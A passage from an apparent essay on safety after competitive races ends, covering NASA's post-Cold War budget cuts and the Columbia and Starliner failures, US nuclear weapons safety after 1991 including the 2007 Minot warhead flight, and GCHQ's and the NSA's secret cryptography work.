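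The end of the Cold War then removed the competition with the Soviet Union, which the board called "the most important political underpinning" of human spaceflight. Washington also paid less attention to American nuclear weapons after 1991. NASA could no longer present its projects as urgent, but it kept all its major programmes, including the development of a space station, and tried to do more with less money.

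Much of the money for this came from the Shuttle's budget, which lost about 40 per cent of its purchasing power between 1993 and 2003. In 1994 the White House budget office ruled that NASA had to cover any overspending on the station from its human spaceflight budget, where the Shuttle was the only other large programme. In 1997 alone, NASA moved $190 million from the Shuttle to the station. Spending on Shuttle upgrades, which included safety improvements, fell from $455 million in 1994 to $175 million in 1999.

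| People working on the Shuttle | 1993 | 2002 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| NASA employees | 3,781 | 1,718 | −55% |
| of whom at headquarters | 120 | 12 | −90% |
| Contractors' employees | 26,310 | 15,744 | −40% |
| Total | 30,091 | 17,462 | −42% |

The Columbia Accident Investigation Board's figures cover everyone who worked on the Shuttle, so they don't show how many safety specialists left. Some of the cuts may have been sensible, since a 1994 review by the National Academy of Public Administration found that the early ones came mainly from greater efficiency.

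The later cuts were harder to defend. In 1995 a committee under Christopher Kraft, an Apollo veteran, called the Shuttle "a mature and reliable system" and advised NASA to reduce its oversight, freeze the design and hand operations to one company. The Aerospace Safety Advisory Panel replied that this "smacks of a complacency which may lead to serious mishaps". José Garcia, a senior engineer at Kennedy Space Center, objected in a letter to President Clinton that NASA was giving up a system in which NASA and contractor engineers checked each other's work. Bryan O'Connor, who ran the Shuttle programme at headquarters, resigned when NASA moved control back to the Johnson Space Center, where it had been before the Challenger accident.

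NASA's leaders largely followed Kraft's advice. After two close calls on a flight in July 1999, the administrator, Daniel Goldin, appointed a review team, which warned against "success-engendered safety optimism". By 2000 NASA's leaders had accepted that the staff cuts had gone too far, and they started hiring again. In 2001 NASA planned to spend $1.84 billion on upgrades over five years, but a year later it cut the plan by a third, mainly because the cost of operating the Shuttle was rising.

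### Columbia and the foam

On 16 January 2003, about 82 seconds after Columbia's launch, a piece of insulating foam weighing about three-quarters of a kilogram came off the fuel tank. It hit the left wing at roughly 800 kilometres an hour and broke a hole in a heat-resistant panel. When Columbia returned on 1 February, hot gas entered the wing and the spacecraft broke up over Texas, killing all seven astronauts.

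The original design rules did not allow debris from the shuttle's external tank to hit the spacecraft, but the tank had shed foam on more than 80 per cent of the flights for which there were photographs. NASA came to treat the damage as a maintenance problem, much as it had accepted burned O-rings. In October 2002 foam from the same part of the tank hit a booster. Managers let the next flights go ahead and postponed the deadline for explaining the problem until after Columbia's mission.

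While Columbia was in orbit, engineers tried three times to get military photographs of the wing. Managers dropped the requests, partly because they believed that foam could not do serious harm and that nothing could be done if it had. At the board's request, NASA later studied whether it could have saved the crew. It concluded that it might have been able to prepare another Shuttle for a risky rescue if it had understood the damage early enough. In the board's view, the engineers had been required to prove that the situation was unsafe, as Thiokol's engineers had been in 1986.

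A new deadline for the space station added to the pressure. The station was $4 billion over budget in 2001, and the White House made any expansion beyond a basic version depend on NASA's performance. NASA set 19 February 2004 as the launch date for Node 2, a connecting module that would complete the American part of the basic station. Managers received a screensaver that counted down to the date. A serious foam problem would have delayed flights to the station, even though Columbia's own mission was unrelated to it.

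The date had no technical significance, and no foreign rival was trying to beat it. NASA was trying to show the White House and Congress that it could keep a promise, because its future funding depended on doing so. This deadline was little better for safety staff than Kennedy's had been, and they had less money to meet it.

The Columbia Accident Investigation Board found that NASA's culture had as much to do with the accident as the foam that struck the shuttle. It wrote that there was "no straightforward answer" to whether budget cuts had threatened safety, since the White House, Congress and NASA's leaders had mostly believed the money was sufficient. But it also found that the programme was "operating too close to too many margins".

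### The Navy's submarines

The board compared NASA with two US Navy programmes. One, Naval Reactors, has been responsible for the Navy's nuclear propulsion since the late 1940s. The other, SUBSAFE, certifies that a submarine can keep water out and return to the surface. The Navy created it after the submarine *Thresher* sank in April 1963 with 129 people on board.

Naval Reactors had run submarine reactors for nearly fifty years without a reactor accident, and the Navy had not lost any submarine with full SUBSAFE certification. The Columbia Accident Investigation Board attributed this partly to how the programmes divided authority. The people who set safety requirements did not answer to the managers responsible for cost and schedule, and could refuse to grant exceptions. At NASA, the manager of the Shuttle programme was responsible for the schedule and could also waive safety requirements.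 Naval Reactors also expected its leaders to look for objections when nobody volunteered any. Since 1996 it had taught more than 5,000 people about the Challenger accident, while NASA was repeating some of the same mistakes.

A submarine reactor is easier to make safe than a Shuttle, because it can carry more shielding and backup equipment, and its operators can usually shut it down if something goes wrong. The Navy also had more stable funding. Even so, the comparison suggests that organisations don't inevitably neglect safety when a rival disappears. SUBSAFE and Naval Reactors both started during the Cold War and kept their standards after the Soviet Union dissolved. Naval Reactors also developed its discipline without a disaster to prompt it, unlike SUBSAFE.

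Following this example, the board recommended that NASA give responsibility for technical requirements and waivers to an independent engineering authority with its own funding. NASA set up a version of this. It resumed Shuttle flights in 2005 and flew 22 more missions without losing a crew before retiring the Shuttle in 2011.

### What the accident counts can show

NASA lost two Shuttles in 135 flights, a rate of 1.5 per cent. No one died on the 27 crewed flights of the earlier Mercury, Gemini and Apollo programmes, which might suggest that NASA was safer during the race.

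There were too few flights to support that. If each of the 27 flights had carried the Shuttle's average risk of 2 in 135, the chance that all of them would return safely would have been (1 − 2/135)²⁷, or about 67 per cent. Six of the 27 came after Apollo 11 had won the race, and for the other 21 the chance is about 73 per cent. Even at a risk of 10 per cent a flight, almost seven times the Shuttle's, the chance of 27 safe returns would have been 6 per cent.

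Leaving out Apollo 1 because the rocket was on the ground also makes the race look safer. Counting it as a mission gives one fatal accident in 28 missions, or 3.6 per cent, more than double the Shuttle's rate. But a single accident is equally weak evidence that the race was more dangerous. The spacecraft and missions differed too, so even a large gap between the rates would not show how much of it came from having a rival.

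Any case that safety declined after the race must therefore rest on records of how NASA worked. Some of this evidence is strong. The safety panel and other outside reviewers warned about complacency and staff cuts years before Columbia, so their judgments do not depend on hindsight. Budget figures also show that NASA moved money from the Shuttle to new projects while it postponed safety upgrades. But historians have no equally detailed record of every risk NASA accepted during the 1960s, and the Apollo 1 inquiry found plenty of bad practice.

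The evidence suggests that the end of the race left NASA with less money and no extra time. Its leaders responded by promising cheap flights and later a cheap space station, and trying to keep those promises created new deadlines. To protect the Shuttle's safety margins, they could have dropped a major programme, but they usually chose to expand. An organisation that loses its rival can use any spare money and time for safety only if its funders let it keep them.

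### Starliner and the second race to the Moon

NASA now buys flights to the space station from companies. In June 2024 it sent two astronauts there on the first crewed flight of Boeing's Starliner. Five thrusters failed as the spacecraft approached the station, and it could not move forward until the crew and controllers recovered some of them. In February 2026 NASA classified the flight as a Type A mishap, its most serious category, although nobody was hurt. Its investigators blamed hardware failures, inadequate testing, poor leadership and "cultural breakdowns".

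The investigators interviewed 66 people. According to *We failed them* in The Space Review, they found that NASA's hands-off approach had left it knowing too little about Boeing's spacecraft, and that NASA had accepted more risk because it wanted two successful suppliers. Thrusters had failed on both earlier uncrewed flights, and NASA had accepted the problem without solving it. Some interviewees felt that NASA had to show the spacecraft was unsafe, when Boeing should have had to show it was safe. The Challenger and Columbia inquiries had found the same reversal of the burden of proof.

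This time the cautious side won, and NASA brought Starliner back empty. Another thruster failed during the return, and losing one more would have killed anyone on board. The astronauts came home on a SpaceX capsule in March 2025.

NASA was slow to admit how serious the Starliner flight had been. In a letter quoted by EarthSky, NASA administrator Jared Isaacman wrote that concern for Starliner's reputation influenced the initial decision not to declare a mishap, and that the programme at first investigated itself. The mishap classification took 21 months, according to NASA's internal watchdog, the Office of Inspector General. Its report, *NASA's Commercial Crew Program Faces Schedule Delays, Cost Increases, and Safety Challenges*, also found that NASA had been overconfident in Boeing and had accepted unrealistic schedules. NASA had not used its right to see Boeing's flight simulator data,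 so it did not fully analyse failures in the simulations.

Staff shortages are again a concern. According to NASA, the Aerospace Safety Advisory Panel's report for 2025 listed the workforce among the agency's biggest challenges, along with budgets and how it buys spacecraft. The panel warned that recent cuts would leave NASA with its smallest staff since 1960, and that buying flights as a service makes it less clear who is responsible for safety, according to the space news site SpaceQ.

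NASA again has a rival, China. NASA OIG's *Semiannual Report* (2026) refers to a "second space race", and Isaacman wants to land astronauts on the Moon before China does and before President Trump leaves office in January 2029. The Artemis programme has begun well. In April 2026 Artemis II carried four astronauts around the Moon and back, and NASA (2026) has since confirmed that the spacecraft's heat shield performed as expected.

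*NASA Safety Panel Concerned About Artemis IV, Future Access to LEO* (Smith, 2026) reports that in October the safety panel praised Isaacman for turning Artemis III from a Moon landing into a docking test in Earth orbit. The change shows that a race need not rule out an extra test. But the panel was worried about Artemis IV, the landing planned for 2028. The lander will need refuelling in space with extremely cold propellants, which nobody has yet demonstrated, and it will land near the Moon's south pole, where slopes are steep and the Sun is low. The panel plans to recommend that NASA reconsider the mission's objectives and prepare a detailed plan for testing. NASA currently requires one uncrewed landing followed by an engine restart, but does not require the lander to show that it can return to lunar orbit before astronauts use it.

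## American nuclear weapons safety after the Soviet Union collapsed

The Soviet Union dissolved in December 1991, and American nuclear forces lost the rival they existed to deter. The arms race was over, but the United States did not regain its monopoly of the 1940s, because Russia kept a large arsenal and several other countries had nuclear weapons. Over the next fifteen years the American stockpile became smaller and safer. But the Air Force gave it much less attention, and in August 2007 it unknowingly flew six nuclear warheads across the country.

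### The SRAM-A missile

Some of the safety gains came from a dispute that began long before the Cold War ended. Many of Strategic Air Command's alert bombers carried a short-range missile, the SRAM-A, whose W69 warhead lacked the modern system of strong and weak links. Engineers worried that a fire during an engine-start drill, or another aircraft crashing into the parked bombers, might scatter plutonium or even cause a nuclear explosion.

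Sandia had warned about such weapons in 1974. According to Stevens, who worked on the dispute and strongly supported Sandia's side, the lab's vice president Robert Peurifoy tried in February 1988 to arrange a briefing for the council that oversaw nuclear weapons, but got no reply. That July a review panel under Gordon Moe told the Energy Department that "attention to safety has waned". The following year Sandia's president, Irwin Welber, softened and signed another letter and sent it to a less senior official than his staff had proposed, but he got no reply either.

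Senator John Glenn happened to visit Sandia in April 1989 while campaigning for a colleague. He heard Peurifoy's briefing and asked whether the new Energy Secretary knew about the problem. Moe then briefed both the Energy Secretary and the Defense Secretary, Dick Cheney, but the missiles stayed on alert for another year. In May 1990, scientists testifying to a Senate subcommittee unanimously recommended taking them off the alert bombers, the Roanoke Times (1990) reported. Cheney did so on 8 June.

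By then the Cold War was winding down, which probably made the missile easier to do without. But officials had already neglected this danger for sixteen years, while the United States was still in an arms race with the Soviet Union.

### The Drell Panel

Congress asked three physicists, Sidney Drell, John Foster and Charles Townes, to review the safety of the whole stockpile. Their report, *Nuclear Weapons Safety* (House Armed Services Committee, 1990), found that only 52 per cent of American weapons had the modern protection against accidental detonation that entered service in 1977, and only 25 per cent had the insensitive high explosive introduced in 1979.

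Ordinary high explosive can detonate if it hits something at about 100 miles an hour, while insensitive high explosive needs an impact of at least 1,200. Even with no nuclear yield, a detonation could contaminate about 100 square kilometres with plutonium, compared with about one for a fire. But insensitive explosive contains only two-thirds as much energy per pound, so it makes a warhead heavier.

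The panel traced the slow progress to Cold War priorities. Designers had aimed for the most explosive power per pound and the longest range, and building new weapons took budget priority over improving old ones. Officials had also kept old weapons while they waited for replacements. More realistic simulations, made possible by faster computers, had meanwhile shown that some warheads were more likely to produce a nuclear yield in an accident than their designers had believed.

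The panel's main recommendations were:

- to give every weapon modern detonation safety, and every weapon loaded onto aircraft insensitive explosive and a fire-resistant core;
- to set up independent "red teams" that would look for dangers in each design and could take their objections to the Secretaries of Defense and Energy;
- to create a senior advisory committee on safety, security and control;
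- to reconsider missiles whose warheads lacked insensitive explosive.

It also wanted designers to have to prove that a weapon was safe. NASA had reversed that burden of proof before it lost Challenger.

The last recommendation was the hardest to follow, because it could reduce military performance. The Trident II submarine missile carried its W88 warheads, which used ordinary explosive, around a rocket motor whose propellant could detonate. The Navy had chosen this design in 1983 to maximize the range of a missile with eight warheads. Switching to insensitive explosive would have meant giving up about a tenth of the range, one of the eight warheads, or a modest amount of explosive power. A safer propellant in that motor would have reduced the range by less than 4 per cent.

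The panel pointed out that arms treaties might soon reduce the number of warheads on each missile, and the lighter load would more than make up for the range lost to a safer design. The Navy kept the original design. When the Energy Department refurbished the W88 three decades later, it again used conventional explosive. The country stopped nuclear testing in 1992, which made it harder to show that a new warhead would work, but that does not explain why the Navy kept the same missile propellant. The end of the arms race removed much of the military argument against a safer design, but the government still did not adopt one.

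### Withdrawals and help for the former rival

The largest safety gains came from having fewer weapons and keeping fewer of them ready. On 27 September 1991, five weeks after a failed coup in Moscow, President George H. W. Bush announced that the United States would destroy its nuclear artillery shells and short-range ground-launched missiles. He also took tactical nuclear weapons off ships and attack submarines and ended the bombers' round-the-clock alert. Mikhail Gorbachev announced similar steps in October.

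Bush acted partly because he wanted the Soviet government to withdraw weapons it might lose control of. His decision also made American weapons safer. Nuclear artillery shells had been too narrow for insensitive explosive, so retiring them removed a danger that engineers had not fixed. Unloading the bombers ended the daily risk that had worried Sandia. Bush also cancelled the safer missile meant to replace the SRAM-A, but the Air Force then retired the SRAM-A anyway.

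In 1995 the Los Alamos Study Group's *Nuclear Weapons Safety* concluded that retiring weapons had done much to resolve the Drell Panel's concerns. The group campaigns against nuclear weapons, so it had little reason to favor the government.

The United States also helped pay to secure and dismantle its former rival's weapons. In late 1991 Senators Sam Nunn and Richard Lugar persuaded Congress to let the Pentagon use up to $400 million a year of its budget for this. The Defense Department spent roughly $8 billion on the programme over two decades. It helped take more than 7,600 strategic warheads out of service and destroy more than 900 intercontinental missiles. Ukraine, Kazakhstan and Belarus had sent all their Soviet warheads to Russia by the end of 1996.

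This is the clearest example in the five cases of a winner paying for safety and control after a race. It cost less than 0.2 per cent of the defence budget in a typical early year, and Moscow would hardly have let Americans into its missile bases while the rivalry lasted. But Congress acted because the Soviet collapse had created an urgent new danger of theft and loss, and having spare time after the race had little to do with it.

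The United States introduced modern safety devices and took the SRAM-A off alert before the Soviet Union dissolved. The mass withdrawals of nuclear weapons and the Nunn–Lugar programme depended on Soviet weakness or collapse.

### Six warheads on the wrong wing

On 29 August 2007, crews at Minot Air Force Base in North Dakota loaded twelve cruise missiles onto a B-52 bomber bound for Barksdale Air Force Base in Louisiana. The missiles hung from two racks called pylons, six under each wing. None was supposed to contain a nuclear warhead, but the six under the left wing did.

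The mistake began with scheduling. In *Commander Directed Report of Investigation*, Major General Raaberg, the Air Force's investigating officer, found that the munitions squadron ignored its official weekly schedule and worked from informal slides. Planners had replaced one pylon with another, but the change disappeared from the slides and then from the printed schedule, so the crews collected a pylon that still carried its warheads.

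Several checks should have caught this. The Defense Science Board's *Report on the Unauthorized Movement of Nuclear Weapons* (2008) and the Air Force's own accounts describe how each one failed:

1. The crew that opened the storage building had to check every missile inside, which should have taken about 45 minutes. It did not do so properly. To save time, another crew was already hitching up the trailer.
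2. The crew towing the trailer did not inspect the missiles.
3. Minot's control centre did not look up the pylons in its database, according to DVIDS's *Air Force Relieves Commanders Involved in Nuclear Weapons Incident*.
4. The crew chief accepted the missiles at the aircraft without verifying what was in them.
5. The bomber's radar navigator had to inspect all twelve missiles but looked at only one, under the right wing.

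The Air Force had relaxed older precautions before that day. Crews had once marked pylons without warheads with placards on several sides and surrounded them with orange cones, but by 2007 Minot used a single sheet of paper. The Air Force had also stopped requiring crews to record serial numbers and sign for bomber weapons at each handover, although it still required this for missile warheads. Each shortcut saved some work, and until then none had caused an incident serious enough to end the practice.

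The pylons carrying the missiles left storage at 9:25 in the morning, and the bomber stood loaded at Minot overnight. It landed at Barksdale the next morning and stood there for about nine hours without a special guard, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Misplaced Nukes*. Nobody guarded the warheads as nuclear weapons for some 35 hours, until a crew at Barksdale checked the missiles as the rules required and discovered the warheads at about 8:40 that evening, by the U.S. Air Force timeline.

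An accidental nuclear explosion was very unlikely. The W80 warheads had modern detonation safety features and insensitive explosive, and Raaberg found that the crew could not have armed or launched the missiles. But in an emergency the crew could have dropped the missiles to lighten the aircraft, believing they were harmless. Thieves would also have faced far less security than usual.

### Attention, status and expertise

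The Air Force relieved several commanders and barred Minot's bomber wing from handling nuclear weapons. It then emerged that in 2006 the military had also mistakenly sent Taiwan four nose-section assemblies for nuclear missiles instead of helicopter batteries, and had not recovered them until March 2008. That June, Defense Secretary Robert Gates dismissed the Air Force's civilian and military heads and appointed a task force under James Schlesinger, a former defense secretary.

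Schlesinger's group, the Secretary of Defense Task Force on DoD Nuclear Weapons Management, traced the decline to decisions made after the Cold War. Its report, *The Air Force's Nuclear Mission* (2008), starts in 1992, when Strategic Air Command ended and its bombers went to a command dominated by fighter pilots. That year, ten of a bomber crew's twelve training flights were for nuclear missions. By 2006, crews commonly reached their units qualified only for conventional war. Promotion rates for bomber navigators with nuclear experience were 1 to 14 per cent below those of colleagues without it. Scheduled inspections had almost entirely replaced surprise ones, so units prepared hard for each visit and then relaxed. After a base closure in 1995, the Air Force had moved about 12,000 nuclear-related items, including the type of part that went to Taiwan, into a system for ordinary supplies.

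The Defense Science Board compared the most senior people whose main daily work was nuclear weapons in 1990 and 2007.

| Organisation | 1990 | 2007 |
|---|---|---|
| Military command for strategic forces | Four-star general | Colonel or Navy captain |
| Joint Staff | Two-star officer | Colonel or Navy captain |
| Air Force headquarters | Two-star general | Colonel |
| Navy headquarters | One-star admiral | Mid-level civilian |

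The board thought there were good reasons for most of the individual changes, but nobody had considered their combined effect. Advisory groups had warned in 1995 and 1998 that expertise was fading, so this judgement did not depend on hindsight.

Some of the other evidence needs more care because it covers more than safety. Schlesinger's task force reported that spending on strategic forces fell by about 65 per cent after inflation between 1990 and 2007, but that budget paid for missiles and bombers as well as their safe handling, and a smaller force should cost less. The Federation of American Scientists' *The Minot Investigations* criticized the task force's later report for straying from fixing problems into promoting nuclear weapons. Gates had asked the task force to strengthen confidence in deterrence as well as control of the weapons, and a decline in readiness for war does not necessarily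 make a force less safe.

The task force's second report found inattention among senior officials across the Defense Department but judged that the Navy, which had lost the same rival, had remained a credible steward of its weapons, according to Government Executive's *Panel finds erosion of nuclear deterrence mission widespread at Defense* (2009). One likely reason is that missile submarines had no other mission. Bombers were also needed for wars in the Gulf, the Balkans and Afghanistan, and B-52 crews told the Defense Science Board that they spent 5 to 20 per cent of their time on the nuclear mission.

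### Repairs after Minot

The Air Force brought back strict tracking of nuclear parts and began more than 180 corrective actions. In 2009 it put its nuclear bombers and land-based missiles under a new Global Strike Command, an arrangement close to what Schlesinger had recommended. The task force's director told Air & Space Forces Magazine that the service had been "immensely responsive".

Three and a half years after the flight, the Defense Science Board found progress but also serious remaining problems, and it advised the Air Force to conduct fewer inspections, as Kristensen reported in *Defense Science Board*. More inspections had not been enough to restore good habits. In 2014 the Air Force discovered that dozens of missile officers at a base in Montana had cheated on proficiency tests, and the Pentagon ordered two more reviews. Those officers had no conventional mission to distract them,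 so competing work can explain only part of the decline.

### Safer weapons in less careful hands

Engineers developed the W80's protections during the arms race, and those protections still worked in 2007, when the people around the warheads had become careless. A safety device keeps working when people stop thinking about it, and a retired weapon's design needs no attention. But each new crew has to learn careful handling, and someone has to keep insisting on it.

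This also explains why the decline took so long to show. The Drell Panel was "very impressed" by the security it saw at Minot in 1990. In 1995 an advisory committee of the kind the panel had proposed still found a lot of nuclear experience in the bomber units, but warned that it would not last unless the Air Force renewed it.

Cold War discipline did not make handling nuclear weapons safe. Donnell counts 32 American accidents in which a weapon's explosive burned or detonated, or radioactive material escaped, and several of the worst happened on Strategic Air Command's alert flights. Its crews took great care, but they handled more dangerous weapons than later crews did and moved them far more often.

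Taking the bombers off alert in 1991 reduced the danger of a nuclear accident more than better checklists could have, but it also ended the daily work that had taught crews to treat every missile as live. By 2007 most of the people who handled bomber weapons had never served on nuclear alert, and many had come to see loading a warhead as an exercise.

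## Secret leads in cryptography at GCHQ and the NSA

By the end of 1973 GCHQ, Britain's signals-intelligence agency, had a working method of public-key cryptography, in which anyone can encrypt a message with a published key but only the holder of a second, private key can read it. GCHQ decided the method was too expensive to use and kept it secret until 1997, about twenty years after American researchers published the same ideas. The NSA, its American counterpart, did more with its secret knowledge, strengthening public encryption in some ways and weakening it in others, because its job was both to protect American communications and to read other people's.

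The American atomic bomb and AT&T's control of the telephones were public knowledge, but few people outside GCHQ and the NSA knew what the agencies had discovered, so nobody could press them to share it. The agencies also could not tell how close outsiders were to catching up.

### Encryption without a shared key

In the 1960s, two people who wanted to exchange secret messages first had to share a key, the secret setting that scrambled and unscrambled the text. Somebody had to deliver the key. Singh's *Unsung Heroes of Cryptography* describes banks sending vetted riders across the country with padlocked briefcases, and the US government moving keys by the ton. Every new military radio added to the cost, and a courier could sell the keys to an enemy. In 1969 James Ellis, a GCHQ cryptographer, began looking for a cheaper way.

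Like everyone else, Ellis had assumed that two people could not communicate secretly without first sharing a secret. In *The history of Non-Secret Encryption*, he credits a wartime Bell Telephone report with changing his mind. The report suggested that the person receiving a call should add noise to the line. An eavesdropper would hear only noise, but the recipient knew exactly what he had added and could subtract it. The two people needed no shared secret because the recipient took part in the encryption.

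Ellis then proved that a similar method could work for digital messages, using three enormous look-up tables that anyone could own. The recipient picks a random number, looks it up in the first table and sends the result to the sender. The sender uses that result and the message to find an entry in the second table, and sends the entry back. The third table lets the recipient recover the message from that entry and the original random number. An eavesdropper would have to search the tables for the random number or the message, and with numbers 100 bits long there would be about 10³⁰ possibilities. Nobody could build such tables. *The Possibility of Secure Non-Secret Digital Encryption*, Ellis's report of January 1970, claimed only that such a system could exist in theory.

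GCHQ's chief mathematician saw nothing wrong with the idea but did not know what to do with it. Several mathematicians and engineers studied it between 1970 and 1973 without useful results, according to Cocks (2008), in *The Growth and Development of Public Key Cryptography*.

### Cocks's scheme and Williamson's key exchange

Clifford Cocks joined GCHQ in September 1973 after doctoral study in number theory. About six weeks later his mentor described Ellis's problem to him, and Cocks had a solution by the next day. He used the fact that multiplying two large prime numbers is easy, while recovering them from their product is very hard.

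The scheme in Cocks (1973), in *A Note on 'Non-Secret Encryption'*, works like this with small numbers:

1. The recipient picks two primes, 5 and 7, keeps them secret and publishes their product, 35.
2. The sender wants to send the number 12. She raises 12 to the power of 35, divides by 35 and sends the remainder, which is 3.
3. The recipient raises 3 to the power of 5, which gives 243, and divides by 7. The remainder is 5.
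4. He also raises 3 to the power of 3, which gives 27, and divides by 5. The remainder is 2.
5. The only number below 35 that leaves 5 when divided by 7 and 2 when divided by 5 is 12, so that was the message.

The recipient needs the secret primes, 5 and 7, to work out which powers to use in steps 3 and 4. He uses 5 in step 3 because 5 × 5 is one more than a multiple of 6, which is 7 − 1. He uses 3 in step 4 because 7 × 3 is one more than a multiple of 4, which is 5 − 1. Anyone can factor 35 into 5 × 7, but real systems use products hundreds of digits long.

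Ronald Rivest, Adi Shamir and Leonard Adleman of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology found essentially the same method in 1977, now called RSA after their initials. Their version allows faster encryption because the sender can use a small exponent instead of the product itself. Ellis called the differences superficial.

Malcolm Williamson, a school friend of Cocks who had also joined GCHQ, did not believe non-secret encryption was possible. He spent five hours at home looking for a mistake and found a second method. The version in *Non-Secret Encryption Using a Finite Field* (Williamson, 1974) required three transmissions for each message. He later found a simpler version that lets two people create a shared key while an eavesdropper listens.

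Suppose everyone knows the numbers 3 and 17. One person secretly picks 6, raises 3 to that power, divides by 17 and sends the remainder, 15. The other secretly picks 7, does the same and sends 11. The first person then raises 11 to the power of 6, and the second raises 15 to the power of 7. Both divide by 17 and get a remainder of 8, which they can use as their key. An eavesdropper who has seen 15 and 11 still needs the 6 or the 7 to work out the key, and with large numbers nobody knows a fast way for an ordinary computer to find them. Whitfield Diffie and Martin Hellman of Stanford University published this method in November 1976.

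### Too expensive to use

In Chalkdust's *In conversation with Clifford Cocks*, Cocks says that GCHQ very seriously considered using his scheme but concluded, correctly for the time, that it would cost too much. It would have needed special hardware and would still have been slow, so there was little point in using it when the whole aim was to save money on keys.

Williamson (1976), in *Thoughts on Cheaper Non-Secret Encryption*, was a little more hopeful. He guessed that a minicomputer would take about five minutes to produce a 1,600-bit key, and thought that special hardware could do much better. Five minutes was too long for a soldier's radio but might have been acceptable for an embassy waiting for a courier, so slow computation alone may not explain why GCHQ left the idea unused.

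Williamson had also come to doubt the whole theory because he could not prove that his method was secure, and he regretted lacking the background to follow the published work on the difficulty of computations. He could ask only colleagues with a security clearance for help. Campbell points out in *Going to War over Prime Numbers* that an academic in this position could have asked the best people in the world.

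GCHQ's managers saw no way to patent the methods without revealing them, and doubted that anyone could patent mathematics. According to Singh's *The Alternative History of Public-Key Cryptography* (1999), when Diffie and Hellman applied for a patent, Williamson wanted to go public to block it, but his managers overruled him. In 1984 GCHQ began to consider publishing its work, partly to impress new customers outside the armed forces. It dropped the plan when a retired intelligence officer, Peter Wright, embarrassed the government with his memoirs, *Spycatcher*. GCHQ finally released the work in 1997, a few weeks after Ellis died, because Cocks was going to give a public talk on newer research and GCHQ expected people to ask about the old rumours.

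Ellis defended secrecy in his own 1987 history. He thought cryptographers should normally reveal their work only after showing that "no further benefit can be obtained from continued secrecy". Even by that standard, GCHQ waited too long to disclose its methods, because they had been in scientific journals for almost two decades.

Some historians at first doubted the British claim because GCHQ put retyped papers online and would not provide copies of the originals. The evidence is now fairly good. A scan of Ellis's 1970 report is available with its secrecy markings, and Bomgardner's *Non-Secret Encryption* describes an NSA memorandum of October 1976 that refers to Williamson's 1974 paper. Diffie also accepts that the British were first.

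### What outside researchers did with the ideas

Diffie and Hellman went further than GCHQ by proposing digital signatures, which let the holder of a private key mark a message so that anyone with the public key can check who sent it. Schneier (1998) argues in *The Secret Story of Nonsecret Encryption* that signatures did not occur to the British because soldiers get their keys through the chain of command and rarely need to deal with strangers. He also says the British did not see their invention as a way to manage keys, but that can't be right, since key management was the problem Ellis set out to solve. Cocks's account supports Schneier on signatures. GCHQ was concerned about how to confirm who was at the other end of the line, and Cocks credits Diffie and Hellman's first paper with an answer.

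Openness also exposed bad ideas. In 1978 Ralph Merkle and Hellman published a public-key system based on a different mathematical problem, and Shamir broke it in 1982. By the mid-1980s other researchers had learned to prove that a system was secure as long as a particular problem was hard to solve, and found methods that worked with much shorter keys. The first commercial products appeared around 1985. In 1991 Phil Zimmermann released PGP, a program that let ordinary people encrypt email, and in 1994 Netscape introduced SSL to protect connections to websites.

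Public-key cryptography also proved useful for controlling nuclear weapons. By 1986, American monitoring boxes around a Soviet test site in Kazakhstan used RSA, whose digital signatures could show that nobody had altered the measurements. Campbell reports that a leading American designer of such systems first heard of the idea from *Scientific American*. Nuclear engineers also used the published methods in permissive action links, the coded locks on American bombs.

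Campbell concludes that British secrecy made the world less safe. The actual delay was probably modest, because outsiders published RSA less than four years after Cocks found it, and computers needed several more years to become fast enough to use it. But GCHQ deserves no credit for the short delay, and Singh thinks it might never have revealed the work if nobody else had discovered it. Singh reports that when Diffie visited Ellis in 1982 and asked him about the work, Ellis told him, "you people did much more with it than we did".

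### The NSA tries to keep others out

The NSA saw the new research as a threat. Robert Kibler, one of its mathematicians, warned in 1979 that better commercial products would make interception harder, and that the agency's technical advantage would shrink as more people learned about cryptography.

According to the NSA's declassified history of the period, the agency then "hunted diligently for a way to stop cryptography from going public". It had already missed one chance when it reviewed the application that won Rivest's work government funding. The wording was so general that nobody recognised the secret method in it. In July 1977 an NSA employee, Joseph Meyer, wrote to a professional society on his own initiative. He warned that speakers at a conference might need an export licence for their papers, and a journalist soon discovered where he worked.

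Admiral Bobby Inman, the NSA's new director, first tried legislation. The agency drafted a bill under which a new board could restrict sensitive research for up to five years, and offenders could go to prison for five years. Congress never seriously considered it. Inman then negotiated an agreement with universities under which researchers could voluntarily submit papers for review before publication. The reviewers asked for very few changes. The NSA also began funding outside research, and Hellman was one of the first to apply.

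This was exclusion, and it mostly failed. Universities were harder to control than uranium mines, and a mathematician needed little more than paper.

### A stronger design with a shorter key

The NSA used the same secret knowledge in different ways when it worked on the Data Encryption Standard (DES). In 1973 the US National Bureau of Standards, now the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), asked industry for an encryption method to protect unclassified data. Banks needed one for cash machines, since a thief who copied the message that authorised a withdrawal could send it again and again. IBM had a promising design. The NSA gave an IBM engineer a security clearance so that they could work on the design together, and the result became a federal standard in 1977.

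DES scrambles a message 64 bits at a time, in sixteen rounds. In each round, eight tables called S-boxes each replace six bits with four. An attacker could undo every other part of the design with algebra, so the security of DES depends on the numbers in those tables.

By 1974 IBM's researchers knew of a powerful attack on such designs, which outsiders later called differential cryptanalysis. An attacker encrypts two messages that differ in a few chosen bits. In each round DES combines both with the same part of the key, so the key cancels out of the difference between them. For some S-boxes, a particular input difference produces a particular output difference more often than chance would suggest. The attacker can use this to predict how a difference will probably pass through all the rounds, and pairs of messages that follow the prediction reveal parts of the key.

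In *The Data Encryption Standard (DES) and its strength against attacks* (1994), Don Coppersmith, a member of the IBM team, finally explained how the designers had dealt with this attack. For any input difference, an S-box has 32 possible pairs of inputs, and the designers allowed no more than eight of them to produce the same output difference. They also arranged the wiring so that a change in one S-box would quickly spread to others. As a result, an attacker's best pattern of differences holds for two rounds only about once in 234 attempts. The attack needs it to hold six times in a row, which happens about once in 160 trillion (234⁶) attempts. The attacker would have to get a machine containing the secret key to encrypt that many chosen messages, which is more than a thousand terabytes of data.

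IBM designed DES to resist differential cryptanalysis about fifteen years before outside researchers published the attack around 1990. After discussions with the NSA, IBM kept the technique secret because it worked against many other ciphers and publishing it would have reduced the United States' advantage over other countries. Meanwhile, many people suspected that DES's S-boxes, whose design had not been explained, concealed a trap door.

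It is unclear how much credit the NSA deserves for the S-boxes. Its own history describes it working closely with IBM to strengthen them, while Coppersmith, who helped design them, mentions only technical advice. Both had reputations to defend, but the published attacks independently confirm that the design was strong. In the early 1990s, Mitsuru Matsui found a different attack, linear cryptanalysis, which the designers had only partly anticipated.

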